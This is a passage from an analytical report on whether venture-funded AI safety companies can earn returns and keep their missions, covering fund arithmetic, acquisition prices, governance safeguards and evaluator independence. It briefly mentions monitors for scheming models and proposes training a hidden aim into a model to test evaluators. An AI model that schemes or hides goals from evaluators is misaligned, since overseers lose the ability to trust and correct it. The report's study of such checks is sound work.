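- Total value of the exits, if the fund owns 10 percent of each company: $175 million ÷ 0.1 = $1.75 billion

A company that sells for $300 million brings this fund $30 million, about a sixth of what it needs.

The fund has to start with more than 10 percent of a company to own 10 percent at exit. The usual 2 percent yearly fee takes $10 million over ten years, which leaves $40 million to invest, or $2 million for each of 20 companies. If each company is worth $10 million after the investment, the fund gets 20 percent. Three later rounds that each give new investors a fifth of the company would shrink that stake to about 10 percent.

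The 20 companies then have to sell for an average of $87.5 million, counting the failures as zero. Hargadon writes in *Misguided Policy* that 14 percent of venture-backed companies have historically gone public and another 33 percent have found a buyer, though rarely at the price investors wanted. At those rates, about nine of the 20 would bring in any money, and those nine would need to average more than $190 million. Hargadon estimates that a fund's winners must return 10 to 20 times the investment, which for this fund means exits of $200 million to $400 million.

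One exit at $1.75 billion would also be enough, which is why venture investors like very large markets. Alice's latest round valued it at roughly seven to ten times its annual revenue. At the same ratio, a company worth $1.75 billion would need annual revenue of $175 million to $250 million. Even if the ten leading frontier developers spent a combined $200 million a year on outside testing, a testing company would have to win nearly all of it. A company that sold agent monitoring for $40,000 a year would need only 5,000 customers among all the businesses that use agents. A fund manager choosing between equally good founders therefore has a financial reason to pick the one selling to ordinary businesses, even if the other would do more about severe risk.

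Small funds face much the same problem. A $14 million fund, the size of Mythos's first, needs only $49 million from exits to triple its limited partners' money. But if it invested in 20 companies at the same valuations, it would own less than 3 percent of each at exit, and the companies would still have to sell for about $1.7 billion in total. It could improve its returns by choosing better companies or investing at lower valuations.

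### What buyers have paid

The best-documented sale is Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, which secures AI models and the applications built on them. Palo Alto Networks' annual accounts (2025) list the price as $634.5 million, nearly all in cash. F5, which sells software for running and securing applications, paid $180 million for CalypsoAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025).

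Other prices are less certain. Calcalist's *Inside Yaron Singer’s surprising $400M sale to Cisco* bases its $400 million figure for Robust Intelligence on US press reports, while Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* estimates about $500 million. Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* estimates a price of $300 million for Lakera, which secures applications built on AI agents. Check Point later reported paying about $190 million in net cash. Both figures could be right, because net cash subtracts Lakera's own cash and may leave out shares or later payments.

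| Company | Buyer | Date | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | $400 million to $500 million | Press reports and an analyst's estimate |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | July 2025 | $634.5 million | Buyer's accounts |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | Buyer's announcement |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million | Forrester |
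| Lakera | Check Point | Late 2025 | About $190 million net cash | Buyer's results |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | Not disclosed | |

The five known prices total about $1.66 billion, using the lower figure for Robust Intelligence. A fund that had owned 10 percent of all five companies would have received about $166 million, slightly less than the $175 million it needed. The higher estimates for Robust Intelligence and Lakera would bring the fund's share to $187 million. A real fund is unlikely to own 10 percent of every successful company in its field.

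These were good results for the individual companies. Robust Intelligence had raised $44 million, according to Calcalist, so it sold for at least nine times that. CalypsoAI sold for more than four times what it had raised. Investors earned less than these multiples suggest, because founders and staff own shares too. If CalypsoAI's investors held 60 percent of the company, they would have received $108 million for the $45 million or less they put in.

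Valuations from funding rounds are weaker evidence than sales. In a round, new investors buy a small part of the company, and the valuation applies their price to every share. Earlier investors usually receive no cash, and the new shares often carry a right to be repaid first, which makes them worth more than the old ones. Reports of a valuation may also conflict. Alice's chief executive told Bloomberg that its round valued the company at close to $1 billion, but an Israeli outlet put the figure at $700 million to $800 million, as Dina reported.

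Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation also comes from a funding round. On paper, a 10 percent stake would be worth $125 million, or about 70 percent of what the example fund needs. At the $5 billion OpenAI considered paying, the stake would have brought in $500 million. That is the best evidence so far that a company whose research bears on severe risk could produce venture returns, but it was only a possible offer.

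Most companies fall far short of that, as Promptfoo shows. Investors valued it at a reported $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. If OpenAI paid that amount, a 10 percent stake would have returned about 5 percent of the fund's target.

### What became of the products and the research

The buyers folded the products into larger ones. Palo Alto Networks planned to add Protect AI's team and technology to Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform, according to RTTNews' *Palo Alto Networks Finalizes Acquisition Of Protect AI* (2025). CrowdStrike (2025) bought Pangea to extend its Falcon platform, and F5 added CalypsoAI's tools to its own platform. OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents.

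This probably makes the safeguards available to many more businesses than the start-ups could have reached alone. But a company that wants only the safeguard may now have to buy it from a supplier that also sells many other products.

The buyers also wanted the companies' staff. Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's staff replacement share awards worth $106.5 million and counted about three quarters of that as pay for future work. Cisco formed a team called Foundation AI from experts who came with Robust Intelligence. Check Point planned to make Lakera the basis of a new research centre for AI security, according to SecurityWeek.

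So the research continues, but it serves the buyers' customers. In F5's announcement, CalypsoAI's chief executive said businesses want to reduce the risk of data leaks, unsafe outputs and compliance failures. These harms fall mostly on the customer. None of the companies in the table was acquired mainly because it could detect scheming or stop an engineered pandemic. The acquisitions are fairly good evidence that investors can profit from protecting businesses that use AI, but almost no evidence that they can profit from reducing severe risk.

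They may also be hard to repeat. F5 expected CalypsoAI to make no material difference to its revenue, which was $780 million in a single quarter, so it was presumably paying more for technology and staff than for sales. Forrester says that security firms bought start-ups to fill a gap in their products instead of building the missing tools themselves. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Check Point and F5 have now filled that gap, and Ynetnews lists three more security firms that have made similar purchases. A start-up founded in 2026 may not be ready for sale until 2031, and by then it will need to offer something these buyers still lack.

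Check Point has kept buying companies, but at lower prices. SecurityWeek reports that it paid about $150 million in total for three other security companies. A fund with a 10 percent stake in each would have received about $15 million.

### Competition from the buyers

Security firms that do not buy a start-up may compete with it. Palo Alto Networks reported revenue of $3.41 billion for the fourth quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, which means it takes in about as much every three days as Alice does in a year. It can add AI protection to a customer's existing contract, so the customer's lawyers and engineers don't have to check a new supplier.

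A start-up can lose to such a bundle even when its product is better and the public would gain from it. Suppose attacks would cost a customer $500,000 a year without a filter. The start-up's filter costs $100,000 a year and stops 95 percent of attacks, while a security firm's bundled filter costs $20,000 a year and stops 85 percent. The start-up's filter prevents another $50,000 of losses but costs $80,000 more, so the customer should choose the bundle. If the attacks would also cost other people $5 million a year, the better filter would save them another $500,000, but the customer has no reason to count that saving.

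Frontier developers are also competitors. OpenAI's revenue has passed $40 billion a year and Anthropic's has reportedly passed $65 billion, according to *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026). Both companies need to keep growing before they list their shares, and some large customers have started watching their spending on coding agents. Cyber defence is an obvious source of more revenue. When OpenAI released its Astra model, it held a separate session on what the model could do for security.

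An AI developer knows its own models better than any outsider and can include a security tool in the price of an agent. Start-ups are therefore most exposed to competition from developers when they sell a small addition to one developer's product, and less exposed when their customers use models from several developers.

The developers' interest in security also gives funds some new buyers for their start-ups. In a review of deals in March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted that AI companies were acquiring firms to bring security expertise in-house. Its examples were Promptfoo and two start-ups that the data company Databricks bought.

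Falling share prices could reduce what any of these buyers will pay. Suppose buyers used to pay ten times annual revenue and now pay six times. A start-up with $30 million of revenue would sell for $180 million instead of $300 million, and the fund's 10% stake would be worth $18 million instead of $30 million. The start-up would have to raise its revenue by two thirds to recover the old price.

Funds that have just raised money could gain from such a fall, because they can buy shares more cheaply and wait several years to sell. It would be worse for older funds that must sell soon and for start-ups that raised money at a high valuation and now need more.

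### The losses in clean energy

Venture investors have tried before to profit from solving a public problem. Between 2006 and 2011 they put more than $25 billion into clean-energy start-ups and lost over half of it. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016) investigated why in *Venture Capital and Cleantech*.

They used public data on start-ups in clean energy, medicine and software that raised a Series A in those years, and followed them to the end of 2014. Ownership at exit was usually secret, so they assumed that the Series A investors held 12 percent. They counted a company as a failure if it returned less than those investors had put in, or if it had gone three years without an exit or new funding.

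More than 90 percent of the clean-energy companies funded after 2007 failed by this measure. For each dollar of Series A money, companies developing new materials, chemicals or processes returned about 17 cents, companies that combined existing hardware in new ways returned 5 cents, and clean-energy software companies returned about $3.50.

A few companies strongly affect these results. Including Nest, a maker of software-controlled thermostats, changes the return on the 2010 investments from a loss of 23 percent a year to a gain of 45 percent. Tesla is missing because it raised its Series A in 2004. Gaddy and colleagues estimate that its Series A investors had made 26 times their money by the time it went public in 2010. The three-year rule may also have written off some companies that were only slow.

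The study gives four reasons why companies based on new science did badly:

- The science took longer to work than the three to five years investors were willing to wait.
- Factories cost hundreds of millions of dollars, often before the technology was ready.
- The products competed with cheap fuel and solar panels, so profit margins were thin.
- Utilities and industrial firms seldom bought risky start-ups or paid much for future growth.

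AI monitors and filters have few of these problems. They are software, they can reach customers quickly, and the sales above show that security firms will buy the companies that make them. The clean-energy losses are therefore weak evidence against investing in AI security.

They are a more serious warning for societal resilience. An antibody company such as Red Queen Bio needs clinical trials and factories, but large drug companies often acquire start-ups before regulators approve their drugs. In the study, 6 percent of medical companies were acquired on good terms, compared with fewer than 4 percent in clean energy. Makers of air filters or protective equipment for a pandemic may be in the worst position, because they must build factories, earn thin margins in ordinary years and have few likely buyers for their companies.

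Gaddy and colleagues warn against concluding that every clean-energy founder should make software, because software alone cannot replace the world's energy systems. They would rather have governments share the early risk and bring in investors who can wait decades. The same argument applies to severe risks from AI. If founders build only what suits a ten-year fund, there will be plenty of agent monitors and too little protective equipment.

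### The cost of a second goal

A fund that insists on improving safety has to turn down some profitable companies, which may lower its returns. *Impact investing* (Barber, Morse and Yasuda, 2021) measured the effect of similar restrictions. It compared 159 "impact" funds, which openly pursued a social or environmental goal as well as profit, with 4,500 traditional venture and growth funds. All the funds began between 1995 and 2014.

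The impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than the traditional funds, after the researchers adjusted for industry, region, starting year and each fund's place in its manager's series of funds. The traditional funds returned an average of 11.6 percent a year, enough to triple an investment in ten years. At 4.7 points less, $50 million would grow to about $97 million in that time instead of $150 million.

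Without those adjustments, the gap in average returns was larger, almost 8 points, partly because few impact funds existed in the late 1990s, when some traditional funds made fortunes from internet companies. But even among funds from the same year and region, the median impact fund did better than only 28 percent of its peers. Returns were available for only 76 of the impact funds, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

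These funds also had little in common with an AI safety fund. 43 percent of them aimed to reduce poverty, and only 6 percent focused on information technology, compared with 45 percent of the traditional funds. A safety fund that buys shares in business software companies invests in a much more profitable market. The study is evidence that a second goal can reduce returns, but weaker evidence that it would reduce a safety fund's returns by 4.7 points.

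Many investors seem to accept lower returns from funds with a social goal. Barber and colleagues studied which funds investors chose from those raising money in the same year, and estimate that investors would give up 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points of expected yearly return to invest in such a fund. Development organisations, banks, insurers and public pension funds were especially willing. Investors whose legal duties restrict them to financial goals, such as many private US pension funds, were less willing.

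Limited partners like these would let a safety fund back some companies with smaller markets, provided the managers had told them what to expect before taking their money. If the limited partners were satisfied with $100 million from the $50 million fund, the fund would need $112.5 million from exits instead of $175 million. Its companies would then need to sell for a total of $1.125 billion, over a third less than before.

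### What a safety-minded investor adds

Additionality is the difference an investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. A fund can own shares in excellent safety companies and still add very little.

Juniper, for example, invested in Goodfire's Series B alongside B Capital, Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Goodfire. The investment may be very profitable for Juniper, but if Juniper had stayed out, another investor would almost certainly have taken its shares, and Goodfire would probably have raised the same amount.

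A safety fund might put $500,000 into a new company that has a 60 percent chance of finding no other investor. It might also put $5 million into a popular round where there is only a 2 percent chance that no one else would have supplied that money.

- New company: $500,000 × 60 percent = $300,000 of additional funding
- Popular round: $5 million × 2 percent = $100,000 of additional funding

The small investment adds three times as much, although the fund spent a tenth as much on it. The new company's work also has to be good for safety, and the company has to find later investors or customers before its money runs out.

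These probabilities are hard to estimate, and a fund has an incentive to overestimate them. Before investing, its managers could record what other offers the founders had and estimate how long they would have taken to raise the money elsewhere. They could also track the companies they turned down. If most of those soon raised the same amount from other investors, the fund's own companies could probably have done so too.

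An investor who looks for additionality will often find companies that others rejected for good reasons, such as a tiny market or weak founders. A fund that needs $175 million can back only a few of those. To be both useful and profitable, it has to recognise good companies that other investors have misjudged. Specialists might do this by understanding the research better. Yet Lightspeed, a general venture firm, led even Goodfire's seed round, so specialists were not the only investors who saw its promise. Halcyon's career grants for interpretability research were probably more additional, because they paid for work that investors could not buy shares in.

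General funds now compete for companies that secure AI agents, so a specialist fund's money adds less there than it did in 2023. It probably adds more to work on severe risks, where the market is too small to attract general funds. Specialists can also offer founders help that is hard to buy, such as an introduction to a frontier developer's safety team or advice on whether a monitor would catch a scheming model. This help counts as additional if the founder would not have received it elsewhere.

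A profitable investment with no additionality can still do good if the profits pay for safety work. Macroscopic Ventures, the nonprofit that bought into Anthropic's early rounds, can use its gains for grants. A typical fund cannot promise this, because its limited partners and managers decide whether to spend their profits on safety. If the $50 million fund reached its target, $100 million of the profit would go to its limited partners and $25 million to its managers.

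## Whether a safety mission survives outside investment

A safety company's investors eventually need to sell their shares at a profit, but its founders may want to publish a finding that customers would pay to keep private, or refuse a buyer that would take the product off the market. The company's legal structure affects who wins such a dispute, but which side can more easily do without the other often matters more.

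### How investors influence a company

A board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. Founders usually control the board at first. As Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a 2026 law article, the lead investor in each major funding round then normally gets a seat, and investors may hold a majority by the later rounds. Long before that, they can often veto certain decisions, such as raising a new round.

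Investors also pay in stages. A start-up that is running out of cash needs its existing investors to join the next round, because if they refuse, other investors will suspect they know of a problem. An investor can therefore get the company to change its strategy without casting a vote.

Investor pressure can work even on a director who cares only about the public. In an example from Weiss, a product is worth 5 to society as it stands and would be worth 15 with an extra safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off funding unless the company releases the product immediately, without the feature. The director gives in because 5 is better than the 0 society would get if the company went bankrupt.

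The pressure to sell comes partly from investors' usual right to be repaid first. If investors put in $20 million for 40 percent of a company and a buyer offers $25 million, the investors get their $20 million back, and the founders and staff share the remaining $5 million. An investor who no longer expects the company to do well will like that offer much more than the founders do.

Employees, like investors, can push a company to favour profit over its safety mission. Start-ups tend to pay low salaries and make up the difference in shares, so employees may also lose money when a company turns down a sale or a lucrative product. Their pressure is hard to ignore when the company depends on a few researchers.

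### The safeguards

Founders who want to protect a mission can combine several safeguards:

| Safeguard | What it binds | Who can enforce it | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Directors, who must balance profit against a public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | A vote of the board and a majority of shares |
| Independent director | Board decisions, through one vote | The director | Other directors outvote the director, or shareholders choose a new one |
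| Trust | The choice of some directors | The trustees | Usually a large majority of shareholders |
| Profit cap | What investors and staff can earn | The company, or whoever is owed the excess | Renegotiation, often during a funding round |
| Nonprofit control | The whole company | The nonprofit's board and state attorneys general | A restructuring that the attorneys general accept |
| Investor's pledge | The investor who makes it | The company, if the pledge is a contract | Sale of the shares, unless the contract binds the buyer |

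Public benefit corporation (PBC) status is the most common of these protections among safety companies, and it is weak. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance between profit and purpose, and in a private company they need at least 2 percent of the shares. At Goodfire's February 2026 valuation, that stake would cost $25 million. Directors must report on the public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders. The law also requires no special vote to give up PBC status.

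PBC status protects directors who choose safety over profit. Weiss thinks directors hardly need this protection, since those of an ordinary company can argue that unsafe products are bad for business, and venture investors very rarely sue founders. But PBC status may be more useful when a company is for sale. When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best price for shareholders. In the first Delaware ruling on the question, a court decided in July 2026 that this duty does not apply to a PBC.

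The facts of that case are less encouraging. The company needed money and negotiated with two existing investors, one of whom had two board representatives. The deal would raise the pair's stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Other shareholders sued, but the court dismissed their claims because the shareholders had not shown that the directors who negotiated the deal were uninformed, conflicted or irrational.

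So a safety company's board could choose a $200 million offer over a $300 million one if only the lower bidder would keep serving every AI developer. But the same rule protects a board that hands control to its investors, who could then vote to drop the company's status as a public benefit corporation. The shareholders in this case complained mainly about money, and nobody has yet tested how a court would treat a shareholder complaint that the directors had abandoned the mission.

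A contract can be more binding. Weiss points out that Delaware law lets even an ordinary company give an outsider or shareholder a veto over particular decisions. Investors can also promise not to sue directors over safety decisions, but courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable and the directors did not deliberately break their duties. Most investors' support for a mission is much less binding. A fund manager may sincerely promise to put safety first but also has duties to the fund's limited partners, and the next owner of the fund's shares in the company may have made no such promise.

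### Why profit caps often fail

A profit cap limits what shareholders can earn, in the hope that they will care less about maximizing profit. Weiss finds that caps are often ineffective or easy to get around.

Some investors buy shares for reasons other than profit. Corporate investors took part in deals that supplied almost 90 percent of the money going into generative AI start-ups in 2023, and in a survey of 79 corporate venture arms, only 11 percent put financial goals above strategic ones such as early access to technology. A cap on returns would do little to restrain investors with strategic goals. Safety companies have corporate investors too. Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire and OpenAI owns shares in Red Queen Bio, and either developer might value the company's work more than the financial return.

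A cap can also turn an investor against safety. In another of Weiss's examples, two shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an even chance of raising its value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lowering it to $90 million, because of the development cost. One shareholder's payout is capped at $50 million:

- Uncapped shareholder: half of $60 million + half of $45 million = $52.5 million, a gain of $2.5 million
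- Capped shareholder: half of $50 million + half of $45 million = $47.5 million, a loss of $2.5 million

The capped shareholder has a financial reason to veto a feature that would benefit both the company and the public. A much higher cap would remove that reason, but a cap that high would not influence the shareholder's behaviour at all.

Caps on returns are especially hard to combine with venture capital. The $50 million fund in the previous section invested $2 million in each of 20 companies and needed $175 million from them. If every company capped returns at ten times the investment, the fund could get at most $20 million from each. Nine companies would then have to reach the cap, but at historical rates only about nine would return any money.

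### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives donations and handles administration for projects without their own charitable status. On 20 January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its main stated reason was that frontier developers wanted more of its research and testing, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It also thought safety work needed to happen on a much larger scale, and wanted to help shape what it expected to become a large market.

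Fifty Years led Apollo's seed round. Juniper, SAIF and Macroscopic Ventures also invested, as did several individuals, including the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. The company did not publish the amount, but said investors had offered more than it wanted to take.

The new company needed the methods and software that donors had paid for. Giving them to the company for free would have enriched its shareholders at the charity's expense, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value this intellectual property and bought it at that price. The remaining nonprofit money is to fund work such as research on scheming and the governance of loss-of-control risks, though Apollo had not settled the details. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might become a company, and says it also told its philanthropic funders, which makes it harder to accuse Apollo of taking donations under false pretences.

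Apollo set up a separate product team, and its researchers continue to study frontier models. Philanthropy still pays for part of the research and for the governance work. Hobbhahn feared in 2023 that the product would absorb the researchers, and these arrangements should make that less likely. But both teams have the same chief executive and board, who can move people between them at any time.

The most unusual protection is a "mission seat" on the board. Its holder must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and has a mandate to put the mission first. The first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI development. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. His refusal is strong evidence that he will resist financial pressure as a director.

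Kokotajlo has one of the board's three votes, so he decides a matter only when the other two directors disagree. He cannot stop them from selling Apollo, replacing the chief executive or moving researchers to the product team if they agree with each other. He can question them and put his objections on record. Under Delaware law, which governs most venture-backed companies, he could also insist on a meeting, because a board can act without one only if every director consents in writing.

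Apollo has reserved a second mission seat for when the board grows to six. With simple majority voting and everyone present, the mission directors would need this much help:

| Board size | Mission seats | Other votes needed to block a proposal | Other votes needed to pass one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The arrangement is weakest with a board of five, because new investors could take two more seats without triggering the second mission seat, and the board could stay that size indefinitely. Apollo also did not say in its announcement who appoints mission directors or who can remove them. If shareholders could replace a mission director after a single vote they disliked, that director would be much less independent than the title suggests.

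A veto over a few listed decisions would add more protection than a second seat. It could cover a sale of the company, a change to its stated purpose, and the abolition of the mission seats. Apollo says it is still working on further governance mechanisms. It could probably agree on these more easily with its present investors, many of whom specialise in safety, than with the generalist funds it may need for a Series B.

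### Luthien's founders keep the votes

Luthien, a much younger organisation working on the safety of coding agents, converted from a nonprofit to a company at about the same time. One reason was that it had joined the second batch of Seldon Lab, an accelerator that takes charitable money but required a for-profit structure. Luthien also found grants too slow for a fast-moving market, and was still waiting for US tax authorities to let donors deduct their gifts. The pressure to convert therefore came partly from the accelerator, before any large investor was involved.

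Luthien had no intellectual property to buy from its nonprofit because the founders had assigned their work directly to the new company. It dealt with its existing grants case by case.

It also modelled part of its governance on Apollo's, but has relied more on its founders. Its charter allows for a director chosen by an outside "mission guardian", but Luthien has postponed the appointment and set no deadline. Meanwhile the founders' shares carry seven votes each. If everyone else's shares carry one, the founders keep a majority of votes until they own less than an eighth of the company:

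- Founders with 12.5 percent of shares: 12.5 × 7 = 87.5 votes
- Everyone else: 87.5 × 1 = 87.5 votes

Founders who started with all the shares and sold a fifth of the company in each round could get through nine rounds before losing control, not counting shares issued to staff. But founders can use these votes for whatever they want. The two founders have signed pledges to the mission, but if they later persuaded themselves that a more profitable product served it just as well, no outsider on the board could object. Apollo's mission director could argue with its founders but would have less power to stop them.

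### OpenAI's profit caps and nonprofit control

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Most of the nonprofit's directors were not allowed to own shares in the company.

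In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which supplied the company with money and computing, announced that it would hire him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and some investors considered writing off their shares. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Weiss takes this to show that formal control may give a board little power when the company depends on people who disagree with it. The directors could have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff.

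Investors had more success in getting OpenAI to drop its cap on their profits. In late 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion on condition that it restructure and remove the cap within two years. Its first restructuring plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control. Former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

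In the recapitalisation that followed in October 2025, the company became a PBC whose shareholders hold ordinary stock, apparently without caps. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a large stake, which will grow if the company reaches a certain valuation. Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the two attorneys general.

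Nonprofit control therefore did better than the caps, probably because public officials had the power to protect a charity's assets and outsiders could appeal to those officials. No official has the same duty to protect the purpose of a privately owned PBC. A safety company that starts as a nonprofit loses this oversight when it converts, even if it pays the charity a fair price, as Apollo did.

### Anthropic's trust and its pause commitments

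In 2023 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a special share that lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how large the majority must be.

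Anthropic added more governance rules before it listed its shares in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that its seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share. They elect three directors and the trust elects four. However, a board committee can reject the trustees' choice for one of those four seats and put the matter to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the listing.

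In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders can each be sure of only three seats, and Anthropic's staff could decide who gets the seventh. Many of these employees presumably own shares. They may also care more about safety than ordinary investors do, but OpenAI's staff did not side with its board, which was supposed to represent the public.

The trust faced no public showdown like OpenAI's. But in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy has no check a model must pass before release and commits Anthropic to holding back only if it is in the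 lead.

Anthropic's reason may be correct, but the episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary safety commitment while keeping its PBC status and its trust. The trust's main power is to choose directors, so trustees who disagreed with the change would have had to replace some of them, which would have been a drastic response to one policy.

On 18 November, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The signers include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want AI built as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’*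 (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic still raised a record sum of over $81 billion.

The signatures are good evidence that many people outside Anthropic no longer trust it, but they cannot show whether its models are more dangerous than its rivals'. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that Anthropic had tried to make developers compete on safety and that "we remain true to our vision".

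Anthropic's next decision is better evidence of whether a safety mission survives outside investment. On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause put off revenue just 11 days after Anthropic listed its shares, but its founders could do this without fear that shareholders would outvote them. However, Anthropic's leaders chose the pause and can end it, and it does not by itself stop the company from using its models internally.

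The listing made one safeguard easier to use, the right of shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and purpose. In a listed PBC, they need only $2 million of shares to do so, which is 0.0002 percent of Anthropic at a market value of around $1 trillion. They would still have to overcome the strong protection Delaware law gives directors.

### Companies that do not train frontier models

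OpenAI gave up its caps on investor returns to raise billions, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause because of its rivals. A company that sells monitors faces both pressures on a smaller scale. Goodfire's three announced rounds came to about 3 percent of what OpenAI raised in that conditional round. If Apollo refuses to sell training environments to developers, it loses some revenue but does not fall behind in a race to build the most capable model.

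Weiss argues that independent directors work best when a company depends less on any one investor and outsiders can understand its technology. A safety company with paying customers and an expert such as Kokotajlo on its board comes closer to these conditions than OpenAI did in 2023.

A typical start-up also has less bargaining power than OpenAI and Anthropic, which could impose strange structures because investors were desperate to buy their shares. Weiss expects a typical start-up that tries this to get a lower valuation or fewer offers. Apollo's popular seed round shows that a respected company can avoid much of this penalty if its investors are sympathetic, but it is little evidence of what would happen if Apollo were short of cash and had only one offer.

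A sale is the most likely test of a safety company's mission, and it is where the large precedents help least. A buyer that owns all the shares can replace every director, abolish the board seats reserved for the mission and drop the PBC status the next day. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's PBC status would not have obliged OpenAI to keep its tools available to rivals.

Only promises that bind the buyer would last after a company is sold. Before the sale, the company could publish its main safety research under a permanent open licence, or sign contracts to keep serving competing developers for several years. Such terms would lower the sale price. If they cut an offer from $300 million to $240 million, a fund that owns 10 percent of the company would receive $6 million less. Investors are most likely to accept such terms in the first round, especially if the founders, like Apollo's,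 have more offers than they need.

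## Whether a paid evaluator can be independent

A safety company can lose its independence without being sold if it relies on the companies it judges. When a frontier developer wants an outside opinion on a model, it usually picks the evaluator, pays the bill and decides what the evaluator may see. It may also own shares in its suppliers, as Anthropic does in Goodfire. An evaluator can therefore depend on a developer in four ways:

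- Fees: an evaluator that reports bad news may lose a customer.
- Access: the developer decides which models, records and staff the evaluator can examine, and whether to invite it back.
- Publication: a contract may let the developer review, cut or delay a report.
- Ownership: the developer may own part of the evaluator, or may be its likeliest buyer.

The best evidence is on fees, because in many industries companies pay their own auditors.

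### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what would happen if the plants no longer chose and paid their auditors.

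Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors about $900 per audit from a central pool. Other plants paid about $480 on average, which was less than it usually cost to take the measurements.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, unannounced.
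4. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the worst quarter $700.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. Many of these readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a false pass, which implies a rate of about 6 percent. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants' readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

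Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest firms. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either, since an auditor could have taken the higher fee and still invented the readings.

Because the researchers made all the changes together, nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with occasional rechecks. An AI company that merely paid its evaluators through a third party might therefore see little improvement.

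AI evaluations are also harder to recheck than chimney measurements, which a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument. Two teams looking for scheming may choose different tests and disagree in good faith. A better check might be for a developer to train a hidden aim into a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman that proposes the same kind of check, in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

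### Credit ratings and company accounts

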